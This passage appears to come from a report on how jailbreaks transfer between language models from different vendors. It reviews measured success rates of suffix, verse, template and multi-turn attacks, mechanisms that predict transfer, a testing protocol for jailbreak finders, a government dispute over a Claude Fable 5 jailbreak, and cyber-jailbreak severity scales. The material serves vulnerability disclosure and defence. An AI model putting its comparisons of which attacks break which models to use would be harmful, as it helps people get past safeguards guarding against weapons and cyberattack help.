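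*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded on 2% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and 15% to GPT-4o, even with repeated attempts. The automatically produced verse succeeded on 9.7% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one attempt. Verse probably transfers better to Anthropic's models than gibberish suffixes do, but the comparison is rough because the models and requests differ, and neither rate is high.

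In a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, Bisconti said that poetry was only one of many styles that could get a request past the safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Claude has several layers of protection and that bypassing one does not bypass the others. They can both be right, because training a model to recognise verse does not deal with other styles, but a classifier that examines the answer can block harmful instructions whatever the style of the question.

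### One fixed prompt on 23 models

Barton-Cooper's 2026 test is the clearest measurement of how well a single text transfers between current models. Barton-Cooper used a template from September 2025, into which the tester inserts any forbidden request, without tuning it to individual models. Getting the template to work reliably on one model took two to three hours. After about three days of checking, it had worked on three of the four leading models tried.

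The later test covered 23 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, xAI and Z.ai, but none from OpenAI. Each model received 179 forbidden requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and about cyberattacks, once directly and once inside the template. Where the API allowed it, Barton-Cooper ran the test both with extended reasoning off or at its minimum and with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its help was. Only a score of 1 counted as a success, a much stricter standard than the verse study's.

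With reasoning off, the template got at least one top-scoring answer from 17 of 21 models. With reasoning on, it did so from 15 of 21. All the DeepSeek models gave in to it almost completely. For three vendors, the results with reasoning off show a sharp change between older and newer models:

| Vendor | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5: 0% |
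| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: about 20% |

Reasoning usually made models more resistant. It lowered the rate on Kimi K2.5 to 23.5% and on Kimi K3 to zero, and K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in most of its visible reasoning. But reasoning didn't make Gemini 2.5 Pro more resistant, and the model used the extra thinking to make its harmful answers more detailed. Gemini 3 and 3.1 became more resistant with reasoning, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 19 of the 29 cyber requests, compared with 26 without it.

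The blocked requests partly indicate which layer stopped the attack. Muse Spark's API returned nothing for 114 of the 179 requests with reasoning off and for all of them with reasoning on, so Meta's outer filter stopped most of them. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, had no such filter. Anthropic's API returned nothing for about half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet. It blocked none of those to Haiku 4.5, but the attack still never succeeded, so Haiku's safety training may have been enough by itself, though a filter can also return what looks like an ordinary refusal.

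Barton-Cooper then removed one part of the template at a time. Removing one part lowered the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 points but left it at 47% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and parts that were essential on one model were often unimportant on another. The same text can therefore succeed on two models for partly different reasons, and a fix that works for one vendor may not work for another.

Some requests did not need a jailbreak. Gemini, Grok and Kimi models answered a noticeable share of the requests when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 direct requests, mostly remarking that the material was public knowledge, but answered none when they were placed inside the template.

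The zeros come from one run of 179 requests per setting. If the requests were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. The score also depends on one AI judge, and the strict threshold leaves out answers that gave partial but still harmful help. Barton-Cooper had been reporting the template to vendors since September 2025, so some newer models may resist this particular text because their makers had seen it. The Grok models were among the easiest to break in late 2025 and much more resistant in the later test, but xAI has not confirmed a fix. A model that resists one well-known prompt may still be highly vulnerable to others. Grok 4.5 gave only one partial answer to the template, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks on the same model in 2026.

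### Conversations over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker reads each reply and chooses the next message accordingly, so only the strategy can transfer.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five vendors. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 1,456 conversations across all the models, with 6,986 attack attempts, or nearly five per conversation.

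| Vendor | Models tested | Success with a single prompt | Success per multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 and three GPT-5.4 models | 2.7% (GPT-5.4), 4.7% (GPT-5.2) | 12.2–24.7% |
| Amazon | Three Nova models | 34.1–64.9% | 7.9–30.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning | 24.0–34.2% | 43.5–88.3% |

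A model's result on single prompts poorly predicted its result in conversation. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in conversation than on single prompts, and Amazon's models did much better, so the finder's choice of test can change which vendors she thinks are affected. Settings also matter, since turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%.

Cisco tested the models through their APIs, without the filters and instructions that a finished product might have. It also chose difficult prompts, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary misuse succeeds. In a second test, in July 2026, Cisco examined the chatbots themselves. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually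 steering the conversation. Succeeding once is much easier than succeeding reliably, but the result shows that the strategy can work on all three vendors' products.

### Does the attack or the model matter more?

Cisco's first test is the best evidence because it varied both the model and the attack strategy under the same conditions. Averaged over all models, success ranged from 20.0% for the weakest of five strategies, gradual escalation, to 29.9% for the strongest, role-play. For each strategy, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points. The choice of model therefore affected success far more than the choice of strategy. The verse study and Barton-Cooper's test are consistent with this, since in each a single type of attack almost always failed on some vendors' models and usually succeeded on others'.

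Vendors can still rank differently from one attack to another, since a vendor can train its models well against one approach and leave them vulnerable to another. *Automating Deception* (2025) automated another kind of multi-turn attack and found OpenAI's models the most vulnerable. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded on 0.2% of illegal requests and no offensive ones. Yet the same Gemini model answered 90% of the handwritten poems, while GPT-5 answered 10%.

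Vendors also don't protect all their models equally. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes an earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded at rates from 25.9% against Google's model to 92.8% against Mistral's. Google had the lowest rate in that study but the second-highest in the test of closed models. The Cisco researchers attributed the spread among open-weight models largely to how much each laboratory had prioritised safety over capability.

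Newer models are generally harder to break, but not every version improves on the last. In Cisco's test, multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against its successor, Opus 4.6. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and also found that robustness did not improve steadily between versions. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked on these models. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

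Opus 4.6 resisted Barton-Cooper's fixed template on all 179 requests, but in *ADVERSA* (2026), where another AI model conducted the attack, it complied in two of five conversations, both times in the first round. One of the two successful framings also worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five conversations are far too few to estimate a rate, but the two successes show that Opus 4.6 was not immune to plain-language attacks.

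A finder with a new plain-language jailbreak should therefore expect it to affect more than one vendor, especially those offering open-weight or older models. She cannot reliably predict which ones from their reputations. If her prompt works on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is almost no evidence about whether it works on Anthropic's current models.

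## Predicting and testing whether a new jailbreak will transfer

The finder of a jailbreak can rarely test it on every model it might affect. Each test takes time, may break a vendor's rules and shows the jailbreak to whoever runs the model. Predicting where the jailbreak will work would let her test only the doubtful cases. Researchers have found several measurements that help predict this, but mostly on small open-weight models, because measuring a model's internal activity requires its parameters.

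### Strength on the source, similarity to the target

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested two possible predictors of transfer: how strongly a jailbreak works on the source model, and how similarly the source and target models represent ordinary text. The researchers used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

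A prompt's strength is its average score over ten answers from the source model. Its success is the highest of its ten scores on the target model, and a score above 0.5 counts as a successful transfer. If a model refuses nine times and helps fully once, the prompt's strength is 0.1 if that model is the source, and its success is 1 if that model is the target.

To measure similarity, the researchers gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal activity that each prompt produced. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose activity was closest to it. If N₁ and N₂ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, then

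similarity = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|

which is 0 if the models share no neighbouring pairs and 1 if they share all of them. Values above 0.5 were rare.

Angell and colleagues then checked, for all 380 combinations of source and target, how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it worked on the target. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so low similarity does not rule out transfer. The relationship between similarity and how well strength predicted success was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The researchers present this relationship in charts and do not summarize it in one number, so a finder cannot convert a similarity score into a probability that her prompt will work.

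This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training. The researchers therefore increased similarity directly, by training three models to imitate the answers that models from other families gave to harmless instructions. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the others. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the imitating model after this training did better on the imitated model than those that had been strong before it. The imitated models had not changed, so for the fixed set of prompts the improvement means that the imitating models had become better at predicting which prompts would work. An attacker could train a model to imitate a closed model in the same way, without sending the vendor any harmful requests.

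### What happens inside the models

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of a suffix that predict where it will work. They ran GCG on four small open-weight models to make 10,000 suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests.

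The main measurement used the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. If v is that direction, a is the model's activity on the request alone, and a′ is its activity on the request with the suffix added after it, then the suffix's push is a·v − a′·v. A large push means the suffix moves the model far from its refusing state.

Push was the strongest predictor on three of the four models. With the other measurements at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and about 37 on Llama 2 7B. On the fourth model, Vicuna, push mattered less than how strongly the request alone activated the refusal pattern. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

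All of this concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues studied only Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Llama, the harder of the two to break, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. Push helped predict success from Llama to Qwen, but the researchers found no significant predictor in the other direction because so few suffixes worked.

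They also changed the search to reward push. This raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 1B from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and rewarding push more heavily lowered it to about 1%. Huang and colleagues had gained about 20 percentage points on GPT-4o from a similar idea, so the benefit evidently depends on the set-up.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* attributes failed transfer to how the target model interprets the user's intent. The researchers removed parts of a prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's prediction of that intent. A GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on the source model, Llama 2 7B, but 35% on Llama 2 13B. The share for text added by a plain-language attack fell from 67% to 43%. The researchers concluded that both attacks had overfitted to the source's parameters, so the target could focus on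 the harmful words again and refuse.

These figures come from one example request and support only part of that conclusion. On the larger model, the added text lost much of its effect, and every word of the original request gained influence. But neutral words such as "to" and "a" gained about as much as the harmful ones, so the figures do not show that the model refocused on the harmful words in particular.

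### Models with the same training

If similarity predicts transfer, two models with the same training data and the same safety training should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this on 150 models with one billion parameters each. For each of 25 sets of training data, they took three models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. They made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then drew 20 answers from every version to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how closely the models matched in which prompts worked on them.

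| What the two models share | Correlation between the prompts that work |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining with a new seed had a much larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than changing the data did. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model remained the best in only 27% of cases after a new pretraining run, compared with 67% after new safety training alone.

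But a template that loses first place can still work. Chang and colleagues tested the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model on a model from another training run with the same data. The prompts succeeded only about 7% less often on the second model. The study counted any coherent answer other than a refusal as a success, and its models are tiny by commercial standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for a flagship model.

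### Where the explanations conflict

Angell and colleagues regard jailbreaks as systematic exploits of representations that models share, whereas on the overfitting account they are fitted to one model's parameters. Chang and colleagues' results suggest how to reconcile these views. Some of their prompts combined the 91 templates with 300 harmful requests, which let them subtract each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty. When they did, the gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Mostly the same templates are strong and the same requests are easy across models, but which template works with which request depends much more on the individual training run. Consistent success on fifty requests is therefore much better evidence that a jailbreak will transfer than a test of one request on the source model, from which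 a finder learns little about other models.

A high success rate on the source model is good evidence that a jailbreak will transfer only if the researcher did not optimize it on that model. Angell and colleagues measured strength with a fixed set of existing jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' results showed that, after optimization, the score partly reflects the amount of optimization against that one model. A handwritten prompt that succeeds every time is therefore more likely to transfer than an optimized suffix with the same score.

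The similarity measure also gives the same value from model A to model B as from B to A, and Angell and colleagues averaged the results of both directions. Ball and colleagues found a large difference between directions, and the results in *SoK*, the 2026 survey, also suggest that direction matters. *SoK* ran 13 attacks directly against ten models, then separately measured transfer to three others. The transfer ratio is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source.

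| Attack | Average success when run directly on each model | Average success of transferred prompts | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | 48.6% | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 18.0% | 0.42 |
| DrAttack | 25.6% | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 7.8% | 0.31 |
| CipherChat | 27.4% | 3.7% | 0.14 |

A ratio above 1 means the prompts worked better on the target than on the model they were made for. The researchers think this is probably because the source was better defended than the target. DrAttack has the highest ratio, but only 11.4% of its transferred prompts succeeded, so the ratio is misleading without the success rate.

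A finder cannot use the 43.4% average, the best in the survey, to estimate how likely her prompt is to work on a particular vendor's model, so she has to test it. An attack's success rate can differ greatly between models. When run directly, the attack behind that average succeeded on at least 91% of requests to six models and at most 5% of requests to the other four. The average also covers only three transfer targets, none of them a closed product.

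### Choosing what to test

She should begin with one current flagship from each major vendor, because a jailbroken flagship can give the most dangerous help. She should then test the leading open-weight models and the older or cheaper models that vendors still offer, which are often less well protected. If her source model was well defended, she should expect the jailbreak to transfer well to less protected ones. If it was poorly defended, her success there is weak evidence that the jailbreak will work on the flagships. A failure on a small model is weak evidence that the jailbreak doesn't transfer, since the model may not have understood the prompt.

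Products built on the same base model probably share most of their weaknesses. Chang and colleagues' figure of 0.984 supports this, but their models had nearly identical safety training, and a company may have retrained its copy more heavily. If a vendor's next model comes from a new pretraining run, it needs its own test, even when the vendor says its safety training has not changed.

When there are too many models to test fully, their answers to harmless questions can help rank them by vulnerability. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts the overall attack success rates of 79 models by comparing their answers. Combining the comparison with the results of five test prompts gave better predictions than using the average for the model's vendor. With 50 prompts, about 2% of the full test, the method scored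 0.94 out of 1 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, where guessing would score about 0.25. With the comparison alone, harmless questions worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones.

The method predicts how vulnerable a model is in general, not whether a particular jailbreak will work on it. It also needs a collection of models that someone has already attacked and scored, which a finder working alone is unlikely to have. A vendor or testing institute could use it more easily.

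For each target, the finder should test both the finished product and the model through its API. The product may add filters, hidden instructions or a search tool, and it may not accept every kind of input the API does. Many-shot prompting, for instance, originally worked only through the API. Vendors can filter API traffic too, so she can be sure of testing the bare model only if it is open-weight and she runs it herself. On closed systems she should record whether she got a written refusal, an error or an empty reply, since this is a clue to which layer stopped the attack. She should also start a new conversation for each trial so that earlier refusals do not affect later ones.

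### Choosing requests and a baseline

The finder can show that a jailbreak works by using requests that the model reliably refuses but whose answers would do little harm, for example because they are vague or already widely available. She does not need instructions for a nerve agent. Real weapons instructions create a new hazard as soon as they are on her computer, and possessing them can be an offence in some countries. She can also limit the length of the answers, though a short answer is weaker evidence that the model would have given useful help.

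Success on a low-hazard stand-in does not show that a jailbreak would work on a dangerous request, because vendors put their strongest classifiers around a few subjects. Davies's team broke one model far faster outside its best-protected category. Choosing a stand-in on a related subject may not solve this, since Ball and colleagues found that similarity of meaning hardly predicted whether a suffix would carry over from one request to another. If it matters whether the jailbreak works on dangerous requests, the vendor or a government testing institute is better placed to test it.

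The finder should also send every request to the target without the jailbreak. Otherwise she may credit it with answers the target would have given anyway. Suppose a target answers 10 of 40 requests when she asks directly and 14 with the jailbreak. Perhaps six refusals became answers and two answers became refusals. If the jailbreak had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 29% of the time. She doesn't have good evidence of transfer yet, even though 14 successes out of 40 would look impressive in a report.

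### Fixing the judge and the number of tries

She should decide what counts as success before seeing any answers. Angell and colleagues observed that weaker judges often counted an answer as a successful jailbreak because it was not a refusal, even when it contained nothing harmful. Human judges don't always agree either. When two researchers on Chang's team independently labelled 1,200 answers as refusals or not, their agreement score was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If she uses one written standard and one judge for all targets, she at least won't mistake a change of judge for a difference between vendors.

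The number of tries matters just as much. In Angell and colleagues' data, nearly one prompt in five got both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten answers from the same model, so a single try could have made such a prompt look either harmless or highly harmful. The finder should choose a number of tries in advance and use it on every target, because she cannot compare two models if she stops at her first success on one and after three failures on the other. She should report both how often the jailbreak worked and on how many requests it worked at least once.

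A transfer test needs many different requests, even if it repeats each one many times. The *SoK* stability test used each attack to make ten prompts for each of 12 questions. For the most consistent attack, all ten prompts had the same outcome on 11 of the questions, so the last nine added almost no information. But the attack with the highest average success rate across models had mixed outcomes on all 12. A sensible compromise is for the tester to use as many different requests as she can judge properly and repeat each a few times.

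### What a run of failures allows

A jailbreak that never works in testing may still work occasionally. If n independent trials all fail, the highest success rate p still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The last column below shows what that rate would mean for an attacker with 100 tries.

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
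|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 179 | 1.7% | 81% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |

Thirty failures, which might take the finder an afternoon, therefore don't rule out a jailbreak that works one time in ten. Even the 179 failures in Barton-Cooper's test of each resistant model don't rule out a success rate that would matter to a persistent attacker. At 1.5% per try, for example, 100 independent tries would have about a 78% chance of at least one success.

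These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may well be zero. They also assume that tries are independent, which real tries are not. Thirty failures from ten tries at each of three requests are therefore weaker evidence than 30 failures from one try at each of 30 different requests. The finder should report "no successes in 30 requests, one try each" and leave out "not affected", which a vendor could take as permission to do nothing.

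### Exact prompt and adapted technique

For each target model, the finder should record results for the exact prompt separately from results for any version she adapted to that model. In the *SoK* table, GPTFuzzer succeeded 52.2% of the time when run directly against each model, but only 7.8% of the time with reused prompts made elsewhere. The two figures cover different sets of models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation. Still, someone who tried only the reused prompts could easily have concluded that the technique was no threat.

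If the exact prompt works on a vendor's model, anyone who obtains a copy can use it at once. If only an adapted version works, an attacker needs some skill and time, but blocking the original wording will not help. For adapted attempts, the finder should set the same time limit for each target and note the hours and number of messages she used. If she fails, she should report "no success after two hours" rather than "the technique does not transfer", because a longer attempt might succeed.

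Public claims that a jailbreak "works on all models" often come with only a few screenshots. A screenshot, if genuine, shows that an answer appeared once, but not how many attempts failed. If a jailbreak succeeds on 5% of tries and someone tries it 50 times on each of four models, the chance of at least one success is about 92% for a given model and about 73% for all four. That person could truthfully post a success from every model, even though the method usually fails. A vendor that reads the post, tries the prompt five times and gets five refusals may dismiss the report, and both sides would have misread the evidence.

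### Rules, logs and the law

Vendors' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, whatever the motive. A finder who tests four vendors' models may therefore break four contracts. The most likely penalty is losing her accounts, which would also stop her from checking any later fix. A vendor could in principle also sue. Permission from one vendor, such as through a bug bounty, does not cover the others, and the terms of that permission may restrict what she does with the jailbreak elsewhere.

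Criminal law is less clear. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021), which held that people who are entitled to access information do not break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Neither the ruling nor the policy was written with jailbreaks in mind, and neither protects a researcher from civil claims or the laws of other countries. If she plans to test many vendors, she should ask for written permission or get legal advice first.

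Testing a jailbreak on a closed model also reveals it to the vendor. The vendor can keep the prompts it receives, and its monitoring may flag the researcher's within minutes. In effect, she has told the vendor about the method without an explanation, a contact address or a confidentiality agreement. The vendor may block the prompt before she finishes testing, in which case later failures would reflect the block, not a failure to transfer. She can reduce this problem by completing all the trials on one target within a short period and recording when she ran each one.

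Other companies may see the prompts as well. Helm and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors, and Angell and colleagues used an OpenAI model to judge answers from other developers' models. Both choices are reasonable for published attacks, but each service that receives an unpublished one could store or leak it. A finder can reduce this exposure by starting with open-weight models on her own computer and judging the answers herself or with a local model.

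She can also leave some models untested, because their vendors can run the same tests without risking an account. If she reports that a jailbreak worked on two named models, includes the trial counts, and says she has not tried it on a third, the third model's vendor has enough reason to investigate.

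## Estimating what transfer adds for attackers

The value of transfer to an attacker depends more on which models a jailbreak works on than on how many. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will give it, and will usually choose the most capable one available, so a jailbreak that works on eight models is not eight times as useful as one that works on a single model.

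### The best model an attacker can reach

Suppose we could score how much help each model gives with a particular attack. Let b be the best score an attacker can get without a jailbreak, either from public tools or from models that answer when asked directly. Let c₁ to cₙ be the scores of the n models on which the jailbreak works. The capability gain is then

gain = max(c₁, …, cₙ) − b

or zero if the result is negative. Take invented scores, with b at 60. A jailbreak that works on a model scoring 65 gives a gain of 5. If it transfers to a model scoring 90, the gain jumps to 30. If it then transfers to two more models scoring 70 and 80, the gain stays at 30. Transfer adds most when it reaches a model that can do something no unguarded model can.

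The weaker models still give the attacker a fallback. If the vendor of the 90-point model fixes the flaw, she can move to the 80-point model and keep a gain of 20. How long she keeps it depends on the slowest vendor. Suppose several equally capable models are vulnerable and each vendor independently has a 70% chance of blocking the jailbreak within a month. The chance that at least one model is still vulnerable after that month is 30% with one vendor, 51% with two, 66% with three and 76% with four, so each extra model adds less than the one before. Real vendors don't act independently. A shared warning could lead them all to act in the same week, and a vendor that ignores reports could leave its model vulnerable for good.

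Switching to a less secure model can be cheap for an attacker. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models and found that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost for those two above $14,200. FAR.AI concludes that an attacker whom one model refuses can go to the next, and that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. This is right for anything the weakest model can do, but an attacker who needs an ability that only Fable 5 has gains nothing from a Grok jailbreak unless it also works on Fable 5.

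The number of vulnerable models matters more when attackers have access to different models. Price, location or a closed account may keep some attackers from using the best model, so each additional vulnerable model makes the jailbreak available to people who couldn't use the others. The number also matters when an attacker wants to hijack products that companies have built on the models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on a model that controls a company's live systems. If those two products run on different vendors' models, the attacker can use the jailbreak on both only if it transfers.

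### The Claude Fable 5 episode

The best-documented dispute over how much a jailbreak helped attackers took place in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, because Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used. Only those safeguards kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking ability, so a full jailbreak of Fable 5 would have helped attackers a great deal.

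Amazon researchers got past those safeguards within three days. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon apparently told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). It was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests. Either way, Amazon was in an odd position as Anthropic's largest investor, main cloud supplier and a competitor.

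On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter that invoked national security powers and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody.

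David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, is the main source for the government's reasons. He said that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks thought it inconsistent for a company that presents itself as safety-minded to dismiss the jailbreak as not serious. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on the problem. Sacks said he hoped the model would return once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

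Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that other models such as GPT-5.5 already offered the same help, and that security teams used such help every day. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings of this size, no company could release a new model.

Anthropic's later tests supported the claim about other models. Eight models reproduced the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, including even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap. Five of the eight were Anthropic's own. These results show equivalence, meaning that other models could produce the same output. They do not show transfer, because Anthropic did not report whether Amazon's prompts got past any other vendor's safeguards. OpenAI therefore could not have learned from the results whether it had anything to repair.

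The two sides were also partly arguing about different quantities. Anthropic measured what Amazon had obtained, and by that measure the gain was close to zero. Officials may have worried about what else the same technique could obtain from a model with underlying Mythos-level abilities. Weaker models' success on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report cannot resolve that concern, because the dangerous tasks are those that weaker models would fail. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability and reached only into the "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. But it published no results from harder tasks, which would have tested this claim directly.

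Outside assessments help only a little. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the new classifier's 99% block rate, but Anthropic attributes only the general judgement to CAISI. Resilient Cyber accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. It also mentions that Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, reviewed parts of the Amazon report and discussed it on a podcast, but it doesn't describe her findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" but argue that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. None of these outsiders published a replication.

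The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. Lutnick's statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, refers to weeks of work to "analyze and approve" the model but does not discuss how serious the jailbreak had been. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then, so the settlement doesn't show who had judged the risk correctly. The dispute does illustrate the problem with having no agreed measure of severity, since officials stopped a product used around the world over a finding whose seriousness the two sides had no common way to describe.

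### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

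Capability gain is measured against tools such as scanners and public exploit frameworks. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or speeds experts up considerably, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out.

Scores on this axis depend heavily on the date, as in the Log4Shell example, where the same output is serious in December 2021 and scores zero today. A zero is reasonable for a single well-known flaw, but a jailbreak that can make a model find Log4Shell might also make it find unknown flaws of the same kind. An assessor who tested the jailbreak only on old flaws would then score it far too low. The same doubt applies to the Amazon finding.

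Breadth is the number of distinct tasks, targets and types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. "Targets" here are the systems under attack, not the AI models that the jailbreak defeats. A jailbreak that works only on Fable 5 therefore gets the same breadth score as one that also works on seven rival models, if both unlock the same tasks.

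Ease of weaponization measures how easily someone can turn the written technique into a working attack. The relevant skill is in using language models, which Anthropic separates from skill in hacking. Scores range from low for a technique that needs expert steering and many retries to high for a single prompt that works on the first or second try.

Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. A finder therefore lowers the severity of her report by keeping the jailbreak confidential, and would raise it by publishing. This makes sense for estimating today's risk, but a vendor that fixes the highest-scoring jailbreaks first would give the least attention to the people who kept quiet. The vendor would also have to rescore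 a jailbreak as soon as it leaked.

Assessors can raise the final level but not lower it. Two of the permitted reasons for raising it could indirectly take transfer into account. One is that the vendor has no fix available soon because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model, as a technique that works on many vendors' models may well do. The other is that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other open findings. Neither reason requires the assessor to check any other vendor's model.

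### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum will test this initial version on different jailbreaks and accept public comments until 21 December. Ferreira adds in the Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

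The framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks and also has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Ferreira describes the ends of each range as follows:

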